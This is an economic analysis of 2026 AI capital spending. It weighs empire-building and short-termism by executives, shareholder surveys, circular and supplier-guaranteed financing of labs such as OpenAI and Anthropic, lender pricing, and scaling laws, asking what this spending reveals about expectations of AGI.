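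Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after paying for every project worth doing, not the cash left after all capex. Suppose a company's operations bring in $100 billion and its worthwhile projects cost $60 billion. By Jensen's definition, its free cash flow is $40 billion. If it spends all $100 billion on data centers, its reported free cash flow is zero, although $40 billion of the spending is waste. Managers may therefore have had money to waste even when reported free cash flow is low.

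Even so, Jensen's argument fits 2026 less well than earlier years. According to PYMNTS, the five largest spenders' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion in the latest quarter, and outside investors can refuse to fund expansion that serves managers more than shareholders. But they may not refuse during a boom, when they are optimistic too.

An executive whose pay rises with the company's size can gain from a project she expects to lose money. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and she thinks it will be worth $9 billion. If she owns 0.05% of the company, her share of the loss is $500,000. If running a larger company raises her pay by $2 million, she still comes out $1.5 million ahead. Her decision to build would show only that she expects the data center to be worth more than $6 billion.

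### Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta

A founder who owns a large part of the company has a much stronger financial reason to avoid waste. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta in October 2026, so the same $1 billion loss would cost him $134 million. But he may care about things other than money, such as being the person who builds superintelligence. Other shareholders can't stop him, because his special shares carry ten votes each and give him 60.6% of the votes.

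That control used to limit how Meta could raise money, because selling many voting shares would have diluted it. In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, which it can sell to pay for AI. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting control. He also rejected a proposal to strip his special shares of their extra votes if he left the company, died or greatly reduced his stake. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) points out that ordinary shareholders had no vote on the Class C plan because he could approve it alone.

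*Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026) reports that Meta expects to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years. Zuckerberg's control partly helps outsiders infer beliefs from Meta's budget, since the budget reflects one person's judgment instead of a compromise among many. But they still can't tell how much of the spending comes from his forecast rather than his ambition. A founder who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving soon, and badly wanted to be first, might spend as much as one who gave it 50% and cared only about profit.

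### Reasons to build too little

Many managers who are safe from shareholders seem to avoid trouble rather than build empires. In a 2003 study of this behavior, which they called the quiet life, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked at American states that had passed laws making hostile takeovers harder. Managers protected by these laws paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their companies became less productive.

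Pressure from shareholders can also reduce investment. Suppose an executive plans to leave in two years and much of her pay depends on the share price when she goes. A data center that loses money for two years and then earns a great deal is bad for her, so she could cancel it even if she is sure it will succeed and privately expects AGI in four years. Economists call this short-termism. Because of it, a small budget is no better than a large one as direct evidence of when executives expect AGI.

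### What shareholders thought in late 2026

Shareholders made their doubts about the spending fairly clear that autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12% after its October results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock market analysis. Amazon fell about 7% in after-hours trading, although its cloud business was growing at its fastest rate in almost five years. Microsoft, which had spent less than analysts expected, rose about 4%.

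Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between November 6 and 12. Only 16% wanted companies to use their cash flow to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. According to 聯合新聞網's *美銀美林：基金經理人科技股配置寫20年最大降幅* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the survey, 42% wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets and 33% wanted them to return more money to shareholders. The share who expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut rose from 30% in October to 52% in November.

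Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026) reports that in a BofA survey, fund managers who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* describes the same survey a year earlier, when most respondents already thought companies were spending too much, though 29% wanted them to spend more.

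A fund manager may expect a company to cut spending, perhaps because its lenders are nervous, and still think the cut would be a mistake. The survey also had no question about when AGI would arrive.

### Whose forecast is better?

Executives know more than fund managers about their companies' orders and unreleased models, but they may be overconfident or gain from their companies' growth. Fund managers have less reason to overrate any one company's plans, but they can also follow one another. Neither group is clearly the better forecaster, and their disagreement may not be about AI's progress.

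A share price reflects everything investors expect from a company. Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value, about two and a half times its entire capex for 2026, and it hadn't raised that year's forecast. The fall was too large to explain even if investors had decided that all of that spending was wasted. They may also have been reacting to signs that capex would exceed $300 billion in 2027, or to slower growth in search advertising. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that the bank UBS separates investors' worries into overinvestment, financing and cannibalization, which here means that Alphabet's AI answers bring in less advertising money than the searches they replace. An investor worried about cannibalization could sell Alphabet while expecting AI to improve very quickly.

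Fund managers may also want less spending because they hold shares in several competing companies. In the earlier contest model, five companies spent a total of $4 trillion to win an expected prize of $5 trillion. An investor who owned all five would want them to spend almost nothing, because she would get the prize whichever company won. She could agree with all five chief executives about the size and date of the prize and still think they were overspending.

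Professional investors and analysts also disagree. *Tech-Übergewichtung sinkt* (2026), a German report on the survey, notes that Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to increase capex by 58% in 2027, to about $1.4 trillion. PYMNTS surveyed AI customers in mid-2026, and none of the 180 senior technology executives it surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets.

It is too early to tell whether the fund managers who complained of overinvestment in November 2025 were right. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all had more demand than they could serve in 2026, but companies still need several years of revenue to recover the cost of the servers they bought in 2025.

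### Telling ambition from belief

An executive's own share trades can help show whether she believes in what she is building. If she keeps approving larger budgets while selling most of the shares she is free to sell, she may care more about the company's size than its value. An executive who buys shares with her own money probably believes in the plan, though she may be wrong. Many trades have other explanations, however, including taxes, divorce, diversification and sales scheduled long in advance.

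Zuckerberg negotiated the right to sell a fifth of his Class C shares immediately, while California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. With a fortune of about $240 billion, he could have owed around $12 billion, so selling shares to pay it would not show that he doubts AI. Keeping his special voting shares isn't good evidence of optimism either, because he needs them to control the company.

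Zuckerberg's Class C shares could be more informative, since they carry no votes. The other four fifths become available gradually over eight years if he keeps working full-time, according to Dagens PS's *Mark Zuckerberg kan sälja Meta-aktier*. If he keeps them once he is free to sell, and has no tax reason to wait, he is probably optimistic about Meta. But that optimism would include Meta's advertising business, so it wouldn't reveal when he expects AGI.

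The table lists other observations that would help to separate the two motives. Real executives may have both.

| What to look at | An overconfident executive | An executive who gains from size |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she is free to sell | Keeps them or buys more | Sells many of them |
| Raising money by selling new shares | Reluctant, because she thinks they are too cheap | Willing, if she keeps her position |
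| Pay stops rising with the company's size | Builds as before | Builds less |
| Private forecasts | As optimistic as her public ones | More modest than her public ones |

According to the second row, Meta's plan to sell new shares is slight evidence that Zuckerberg doesn't think investors badly undervalue the company. The evidence is only slight because Meta has said that borrowing as much as it needs could hurt its credit rating, so he may prefer to sell shares even if he thinks they are undervalued.

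None of these tests can distinguish an overconfident executive from one who is optimistic for good reasons, because both would keep their shares and mean what they say. An outsider has to compare a series of forecasts with what happened to tell them apart. The recent record doesn't suggest that AI executives always expect too much. Microsoft thought its capacity shortage would ease sooner than it did, and Anthropic bought too little computing power for 2026.

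Elon Musk expects SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to reach annual recurring revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, a forecast that will be easier to check than most. The company took in $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $58 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow roughly nine- to seventeenfold in about fifteen months. If it falls far short, outsiders should trust Musk's forecasts less, but they will have learned very little about whether to trust Amazon's forecasts.

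## Circular financing and who bears the loss

Executives may also take bigger risks when they build if other people would bear most of the losses. Lenders, landlords and chip suppliers now carry part of the risk in many AI projects. The spending then reflects the beliefs of whoever would lose money if the project failed, who may not be the company that announced the data center.

### When someone else takes the loss

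Suppose a project gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails. The company behind it, called the sponsor, keeps the whole gain but bears only a share s of the loss. The earlier threshold for a large bet still applies, with sL in place of F, so the sponsor invests if its probability of success, q, satisfies

$$q > \frac{sL}{sL+G}$$

If L is $100 billion and G is $200 billion, a sponsor that bears the whole loss needs q above 33%. One that bears half the loss needs more than 20%, and one that bears a tenth needs more than about 5%.

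The share of the loss matters only in relation to the share of the gain. A founder who owns 10% of a company bears a tenth of its losses and gets a tenth of its gains, so her threshold is still 33%.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling described how borrowing creates this kind of imbalance in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a company owes its lenders $90 million and can choose between two projects. One returns $100 million for certain, which leaves the owners $10 million. The other returns $160 million one time in four and $20 million otherwise, an average of $55 million. Limited liability means the owners don't have to make up the shortfall if the second project fails, so they would get $70 million one time in four and nothing otherwise, or $17.5 million on average. They therefore prefer the second project, even though its average return is lower. The lenders' average repayment falls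 from $90 million to $37.5 million, an effect economists call risk-shifting.

Lenders can anticipate this and charge enough interest to cover the risk. In the first example, suppose a lender puts up $90 billion of the $100 billion at risk and also gives the project a one in three chance of success. To break even, it needs $180 billion of interest if the project succeeds. The sponsor then risks $10 billion to gain $20 billion, which returns its threshold to 33%. So the threshold stays at 5% only if lenders think success is more likely than one in three, misjudge the risk, or expect someone else to repay them.

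Owners also have less reason to gamble when they have a lot to lose. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and its shareholders would lose all of that in a bankruptcy. Risk-shifting is more plausible for small developers and for special purpose vehicles, companies set up to own a single project so that the project's lenders have no general claim on the sponsor.

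### One dollar around the circle

In circular financing, a large company invests in a smaller one, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing capacity. For example, a chip supplier might buy $1 of new shares in an AI lab, which then spends the dollar on chips that cost the supplier 30 cents to make.

| Step | Supplier's cash | Supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in the lab | −$1.00 | Shares worth $1.00 |
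| Sells chips to the lab | +$1.00 | Revenue of $1.00 |
| Pays to make the chips | −$0.30 | Cost of $0.30, so profit of $0.70 |
| Total | −$0.30 | Shares worth $1.00 and profit of $0.70 |

When a chip supplier invests $1 in an AI lab and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier gets its cash back. If the lab then fails, the supplier writes off $1 of shares but has made 70 cents of profit on the chips, so its real loss is the 30 cents it spent making them. But if chips are scarce and another customer would have paid cash for them, the supplier gave up a whole dollar. The same deal is therefore much better evidence of the supplier's confidence during a shortage than during a glut.

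A cloud company usually risks more of each dollar, because it has to buy servers and electricity to provide the capacity. If those cost 80 cents, it loses 80 cents when the lab fails.

If a chipmaker invests $1 in an AI lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, adding the investment to the purchase gives $2 of AI spending, even though the lab has bought only $1 of chips. The purchase also isn't evidence that anyone besides these two companies wants to pay for AI.

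These deals are still small compared with the industry's total spending. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, put such equity investments at more than $100 billion so far. The five largest spenders' capex for 2025 and 2026 is about $1.2 trillion, so circular equity could account for perhaps a tenth of it. Barr said the investments were a small part of the large companies' balance sheets but "critical" for the companies that receive them. The deals complicate inferences about labs and neoclouds more than inferences about hyperscalers.

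### Nvidia's support for OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centers. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was calling that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, and Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead.

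In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center site in Ohio for 20 years. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers part of the rent and power payments and a minimum value for the site. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays the difference between that minimum and what the owner can get by selling or re-leasing the site.

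Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The signed guarantee for the first building takes effect only when the building is ready, which Nvidia expects in its 2029 fiscal year, and the main payment comes only after a default, notice periods and a check of the claim (Perera, *Who Pays First*, 2026). Perera concludes that landlords, buyers and their lenders would bear losses before Nvidia does. A landlord can sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which would leave the buyer's bank without that protection.

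Huang said the site could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in revenue. Suppose half of that is profit, and Nvidia collects it when it delivers the chips, before anyone knows whether the data center will pay off. In the worst case Nvidia then loses $105 billion on the guarantee. It comes out ahead on average if

$$100 > (1-q)\times 105$$

which requires q to be above only about 5%. But if Nvidia could have sold most of those chips to other customers, the deal might add only $20 billion of profit, and q would have to be above 81%. An outsider who doesn't know how easily Nvidia could have sold the chips elsewhere can't tell which threshold applies.

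### Warrants, leases and loans

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists the October 2025 agreement, under which OpenAI gets six gigawatts of computing power. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it takes delivery of chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. At $200 a share, all 160 million would be worth about $32 billion. OpenAI might therefore order chips it would have refused at the same price without the warrants, so the order is weaker evidence of how much computing it expects to need.

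Meta moved part of the cost of its largest data center, Hyperion in Louisiana, off its balance sheet. CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up* mentions the $27 billion financing that Meta arranged with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the company that owns the site, and Meta took 20%. Meta leases the site for an initial four years and can renew. It also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years, a promise to make up part of the loss, up to a cap, if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta can therefore leave more cheaply than if it owned the site, though not for free.

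Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly twice OpenAI's total spending in 2025. Oracle has to borrow and build before OpenAI pays, so the contract protects Oracle only if OpenAI can afford the payments.

Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in 2023. If such a borrower defaults, its lenders can take the chips, but they would probably have to sell them when demand was weak. Some lenders rely on a financially stronger company instead. Perera notes that at one Texas site, the repayment schedule for up to $1.85 billion of equipment loans is set from the date Microsoft first has to pay.

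| Structure | Example | Who loses if demand fails | Whose belief it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares | Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia and OpenAI's other shareholders | Nvidia's, if it could have sold the chips elsewhere |
| Supplier gives warrants | AMD and OpenAI | AMD, which loses sales it prepared for | AMD's belief that OpenAI will keep ordering |
| Vehicle with a residual value guarantee | Meta and Blue Owl | Meta up to the cap, then the vehicle's investors and lenders | Meta's for the lease and guarantee, the investors' beyond that |
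| Long cloud contract | Oracle and OpenAI | Oracle's shareholders, then its lenders | Oracle's belief that OpenAI can pay |
| Loan secured by chips | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's shareholders, then its lenders | The lenders' view of the customer and of chip prices |

Companies with strong credit bear more of the risk than their reported debt suggests. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, but more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not begun. These guarantees, commitments and leases are counted at their maximum amounts and not discounted to present value, so they overstate the likely losses. Still, a hyperscaler that has guaranteed its partners' debts has a larger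 s than an outsider would guess from its accounts, so its decisions are stronger evidence of what it believes.

### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to a new vehicle that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that about $43.5 billion of this is senior debt. Blackstone committed to junior debt, which the vehicle repays only after the senior debt.

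If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if the vehicle still owed $60 billion, of which $43.5 billion was senior, Broadcom would cover any shortfall between the sale price and $43.5 billion.

| Chips sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
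|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $16.5 billion | $13.5 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $16.5 billion | $33.5 billion | Nothing |

The senior lenders get their money back in every row, so their willingness to lend mostly shows that they trust Broadcom to pay. Blackstone's junior loan is better evidence about AI, because it is safe only if Anthropic keeps paying or the chips hold their value. The chips are a specialized Google design, and a credit analyst quoted by UA.News considers them harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's.

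Broadcom takes the largest risk in a collapse, though it also profits from the chips. It had already offered up to $29 billion of support in a similar $35 billion deal for Anthropic, which brings its possible payments to about $72 billion. Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time.

Google has guaranteed lease payments at five data centers where Anthropic will use Google's chips. The sites' developers sold more than $15 billion of bonds, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. As with the senior loans, the bond buyers may have been judging Google's credit rather than Anthropic's prospects.

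### What Anthropic's prospectus commits it to

Anthropic's prospectus gives unusually detailed terms for its $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. The table combines the draft prospectus, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, with the later SpaceX figure in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

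| Supplier | Amount | Payments run | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
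| Broadcom-related leases | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice for most of what it had agreed by September |

The SpaceX contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If 90 days' notice applies to all of them, Anthropic is committed to only about $9 billion at any time, and SpaceX bears the risk that demand will fall. The other four contracts reveal more about Anthropic's own expectations, at least while it can pay. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would have to offer the capacity to someone else.

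Suppliers have also agreed to fund some of the payments. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease bills by giving Broadcom convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate is 13% and the notes may also convert at 85% of the market price. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. UA.News puts the potential financing from Google at $20 billion and from Amazon at $15 billion. With Broadcom's $42 billion, that makes $77 billion, or about 9% of Anthropic's commitments. The rest has to come from customers and other investors.

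Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. One is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all investors, suppliers, customers and competitors of Anthropic, so their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic also warns that its margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support, according to Tom's Hardware. These warnings aren't good evidence of what its managers expect, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The contracts are better evidence, but Anthropic tells investors it needs them because future demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", which is a forecast about demand, not AGI.

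### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers have long lent to their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and nobody takes those loans as a sign that demand for cars is weak. The loans are sound because buyers repay them from wages, which don't come from the carmaker.

Anthropic partly passes this test. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its compute bill, and most of it presumably came from customers unconnected to its suppliers. Other investors also seemed willing to fund it, so its suppliers were probably not rescuing it. In the same month that seven of those suppliers, all chip companies or hyperscalers, invested $26 billion, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78.

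Supplier finance can also relieve a real shortage of capital. In its quarterly report, which Perera quotes, Nvidia says that AI companies have plenty of demand for computing but can't yet get long contracts or cheap loans. A bank may refuse to lend against chips because it doesn't know what they would sell for after a default. Nvidia has a better idea of their resale value and could help find another customer for them, so guaranteeing the loan costs Nvidia less than bearing the risk would cost the bank. In that case the guarantee does show that Nvidia is confident, and it allows a worthwhile project to go ahead.

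When Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, announced the $63 billion deal, he said it reflected "strong conviction in the AI ecosystem" and proved that capital was available (as quoted by Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley). The second claim is a little overstated, since Broadcom had to guarantee the senior debt. An investment strategist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's $750 billion AI deals spark AI bubble fears* said Nvidia's guarantee was "as much a reminder of funding strain" as a signal of demand. That seems right, and both can be true, since a supplier may be confident in a customer when ordinary lenders are not.

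### What lenders believe

A lender gets its money back with interest if the borrower does well, and nothing more if the borrower changes the world. Anthropic's junior debt was yielding about 8.5% in autumn 2026, according to thezvi. Suppose government bonds pay 4% and a lender would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. If d is the yearly chance of default, the loan beats government bonds when

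$$(1-d)\times 1.085 + d\times 0.40 > 1.04$$

which means d must be below about 6.6%. So the lender thinks Anthropic will very probably pay its debts next year. It could think so while expecting AGI in 2029, in 2060 or never.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, compares loans from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and companies in other sectors paid 6.1. Loans to AI companies ran for 4.7 years, against 4.8 for the others. Lenders therefore seem to have judged AI companies about as risky as their other borrowers, while share prices implied enormous future profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

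Neither has to be wrong, though. Suppose two companies each owe $100 million. With the same odds, one will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, and the other either $500 million or $50 million. The lender gets $100 million or $50 million from both, so it should charge them the same rate. In the good outcome, the shareholders get $50 million from the first company and $400 million from the second. Equal interest rates are thus consistent with a real chance of a huge success that only shareholders would profit from. (The comparison also covers any company that the data provider labels as AI, big data or cloud technology, and many of those have never built a data center.)

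Lenders' terms change faster than construction does, so they are useful for tracking opinion about demand. The Bank of England reported in December 2025 that the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen from under 0.4% of the debt in July to about 1.2%. Assuming the same 40% recovery, that implies a yearly chance of default of about 2%, up from less than 0.7%. By November 2026 weaker borrowers were paying considerably more, according to a speech by Barr quoted in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026). iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* adds that some lenders had become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies had shelved some bond sales. But a lender may turn down a loan because it already holds too many like it, so even this reluctance doesn't clearly show a change in what lenders expect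 from AI.

Long-term, junior loans without a guarantee from a richer company are the most informative about lenders' expectations. A lender who makes such a loan due in 2040 must expect the borrower's customers to keep paying through the 2030s. If lenders will lend only for three or four years, or only with a guarantee from Broadcom or Google, their lending is not evidence that they share the labs' expectations.

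## Confidence in scaling without a date for AGI

Companies that build data centers, and the lenders who fund them, can expect customers to keep paying without having any view about AGI. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the venture capitalist David Cahn argued in 2025 that this expectation could no longer explain the boldest builders' spending. His main examples were Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. People in the industry were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers, and Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. He largely exempted Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were turning to selling the AI that already existed.

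### Two probabilities of AGI

Cahn imagines a market-implied probability of AGI, based on total data center spending, and a science-implied probability, based on scientists' reasoning. He thought the two were moving apart, since spending kept rising while prominent researchers grew more cautious. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was dead. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, predicted "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. Cahn thought the rush to build might also delay AGI, because labs were hiring researchers away from PhD programs to work on plans that covered only the next one to three years.

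But total spending isn't enough to work out a market-implied probability because, as with the server cluster, the minimum depends on what ordinary customers will pay. If data centers must earn R a year to be worth building, ordinary customers will pay D, and AGI would add G, that minimum is

$$p = \frac{R-D}{G}$$

If R is $200 billion and G is $1 trillion, raising D from $100 billion to $180 billion lowers p from 10% to 2% with no change in the companies' spending. Testing Cahn's argument therefore requires estimates of both D and R.

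### What cloud customers are buying

Cloud revenue grew much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The backlog in the table is the value of services that customers have signed contracts for but not yet received.

| | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, third quarter of 2025 | 34% | 40% | 20% |
| Growth, third quarter of 2026 | 103% | 48% | 39% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $30.7 billion | $33.2 billion | $46.0 billion |
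| Backlog, September 2026 | $561 billion | $677 billion (all commercial contracts) | $578 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of backlog, June 2026 | About 40% | 30–40% | 45–50% |

The 2025 growth rates come from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports Azure's revenue, the first quarterly figure that Microsoft has given in dollars, and La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google* reports Google's backlog. That backlog had been $240 billion at the end of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. The labs' shares are estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, from Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*

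Some of the figures are less impressive than they look. Google's revenue includes sales of complete systems built around its own AI chips. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, but a customer who buys one system may not buy another next quarter. Microsoft's backlog didn't grow between June and September, and its new bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026).

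The bigger difficulty is that so much of the growth comes from two customers. Jefferies expected OpenAI and Anthropic to provide 12 to 18% of AWS's revenue in the third quarter, up from about 6% in the second. If they did, the rest of AWS brought in $38 to $40 billion, 14 to 23% more than AWS's entire revenue a year earlier. AWS as a whole was growing by 20% in that year-earlier quarter, so much of its acceleration since probably came from the two labs.

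Demand from other customers is still substantial. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reports that in January 2026 the 55% of the backlog not tied to OpenAI, about $350 billion, had grown by 28%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also has a reason to build that has little to do with AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets*, he says 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to computers on customers' own premises, and he expects a shift to the cloud over 10 to 20 years.

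### What a trillion dollars of building must earn

To recover a cost C over n years at a required return r, an asset has to earn the same amount each year:

$$\text{yearly profit} = \frac{rC}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before depreciation. The table applies the formula to $1 trillion of data centers, assuming roughly Alphabet's split, with $650 billion spent on servers and networking and $350 billion on buildings. The other assumptions are that the buildings last 20 years and that running costs are 30% of revenue.

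| Servers last | Required return | Yearly profit needed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | $190 billion | $270 billion |
| 6 years | 15% | $228 billion | $325 billion |
| 4 years | 10% | $246 billion | $350 billion |
| 4 years | 15% | $284 billion | $405 billion |

Each extra $1 billion of yearly revenue therefore supports about $2.5 to $3.7 billion of building, provided the revenue lasts as long as the assets do. (Wachter and Wachter's 40% user cost would require $400 billion of profit in the first year, but less each year after that as the equipment lost value.)

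From 2024 to 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft will have spent about $760 billion more than if their spending had stayed at its 2022 level. That includes roughly $60 billion for the half-year between the end of Microsoft's fiscal 2025 and the start of calendar 2026. By this calculation, the extra spending requires $205 to $310 billion of new yearly revenue. In the two years to September 2026, their clouds' annualized revenue rose by about $220 billion, which is enough only under the easier assumptions.

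The comparison could err in either direction. Some of the revenue growth would have happened without AI, and Google now also pays other companies for leased capacity. But much of the capacity bought in 2026 hasn't opened yet, and cloud revenue excludes revenue from AI in search and advertising. Still, the companies could plausibly have justified most of this spending to themselves without assuming AGI.

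### A scaling law contains no date

A company may also build ahead of demand because it expects bigger models to be better. Scaling laws are the main evidence for that expectation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it. If C is the amount of compute, the error L follows approximately

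$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. The formula does not include time, so to get a date for AGI from it, a forecaster has to guess how low the error must go and how fast compute will grow.

| Error must fall by | Compute must grow | If compute quadruples yearly | If compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
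| One third | About 3,300-fold | 6 years | 12 years |
| One half | About a millionfold | 10 years | 20 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, or whether predicting text well enough would amount to AGI at all.

A company can have a reason to build without predicting when AGI will arrive. Suppose it expects a $1 billion training run to produce a model that earns $2 billion, a $10 billion run to produce one that earns $15 billion, and a $100 billion run to produce one that earns $120 billion. It should plan all three. If each step takes three years, it will keep building for most of a decade, and it would stop at a $1 trillion run only if it expected the resulting model to earn less than that. Karpathy's "decade of agents" fits this plan, since the company could sell the agents during that decade.

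Cahn points out that chips lose their value quickly, which weakens the case for stockpiling computing power because it will be valuable someday. A company that buys servers in 2026 because it is confident in scaling must therefore expect fairly rapid improvement, though that improvement could still leave AI well short of AGI.

Analysts can also forecast very high spending without a date for AGI. The bank UBS expects AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. Asianet Newsable's list of what would make UBS reconsider includes slower revenue growth at the labs, algorithms that need much less compute, and larger investments that fail to produce better AI, but not a delay in AGI.

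### Insurance against AI

Some companies also build to protect their older businesses from AI. Google's search, advertising, YouTube and subscription businesses earn nearly $160 billion a year in operating profit, based on the quarterly figures in Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026). Suppose its managers see a 20% chance that people will start using other companies' AI agents instead of search, which would halve that profit unless Google had equally good AI. The expected loss is about $16 billion a year. If it continued indefinitely, it would be worth about $160 billion today at a 10% discount rate, so Google could reasonably spend up to that much on AI that prevented it. This would be true even though the managers saw an 80% chance that search was safe, and even if the agents were only good at tasks like comparing products and booking flights.

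There is already some evidence of the danger to search. On Alphabet's October call, an analyst asked about agents bypassing Google's search engine. Rijo reports that growth in ad clicks had slowed to 8%. Searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but UBS notes that Google's AI Mode earns less from them.

Microsoft has a similar reason to build. It sells office software by the seat, so it loses revenue if AI lets its customers employ fewer people. Seat growth slowed from 7% to 5% in the latest quarter. If agents replace some of those workers, Microsoft can at least rent out the computing power the agents run on.

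### One data center for several futures

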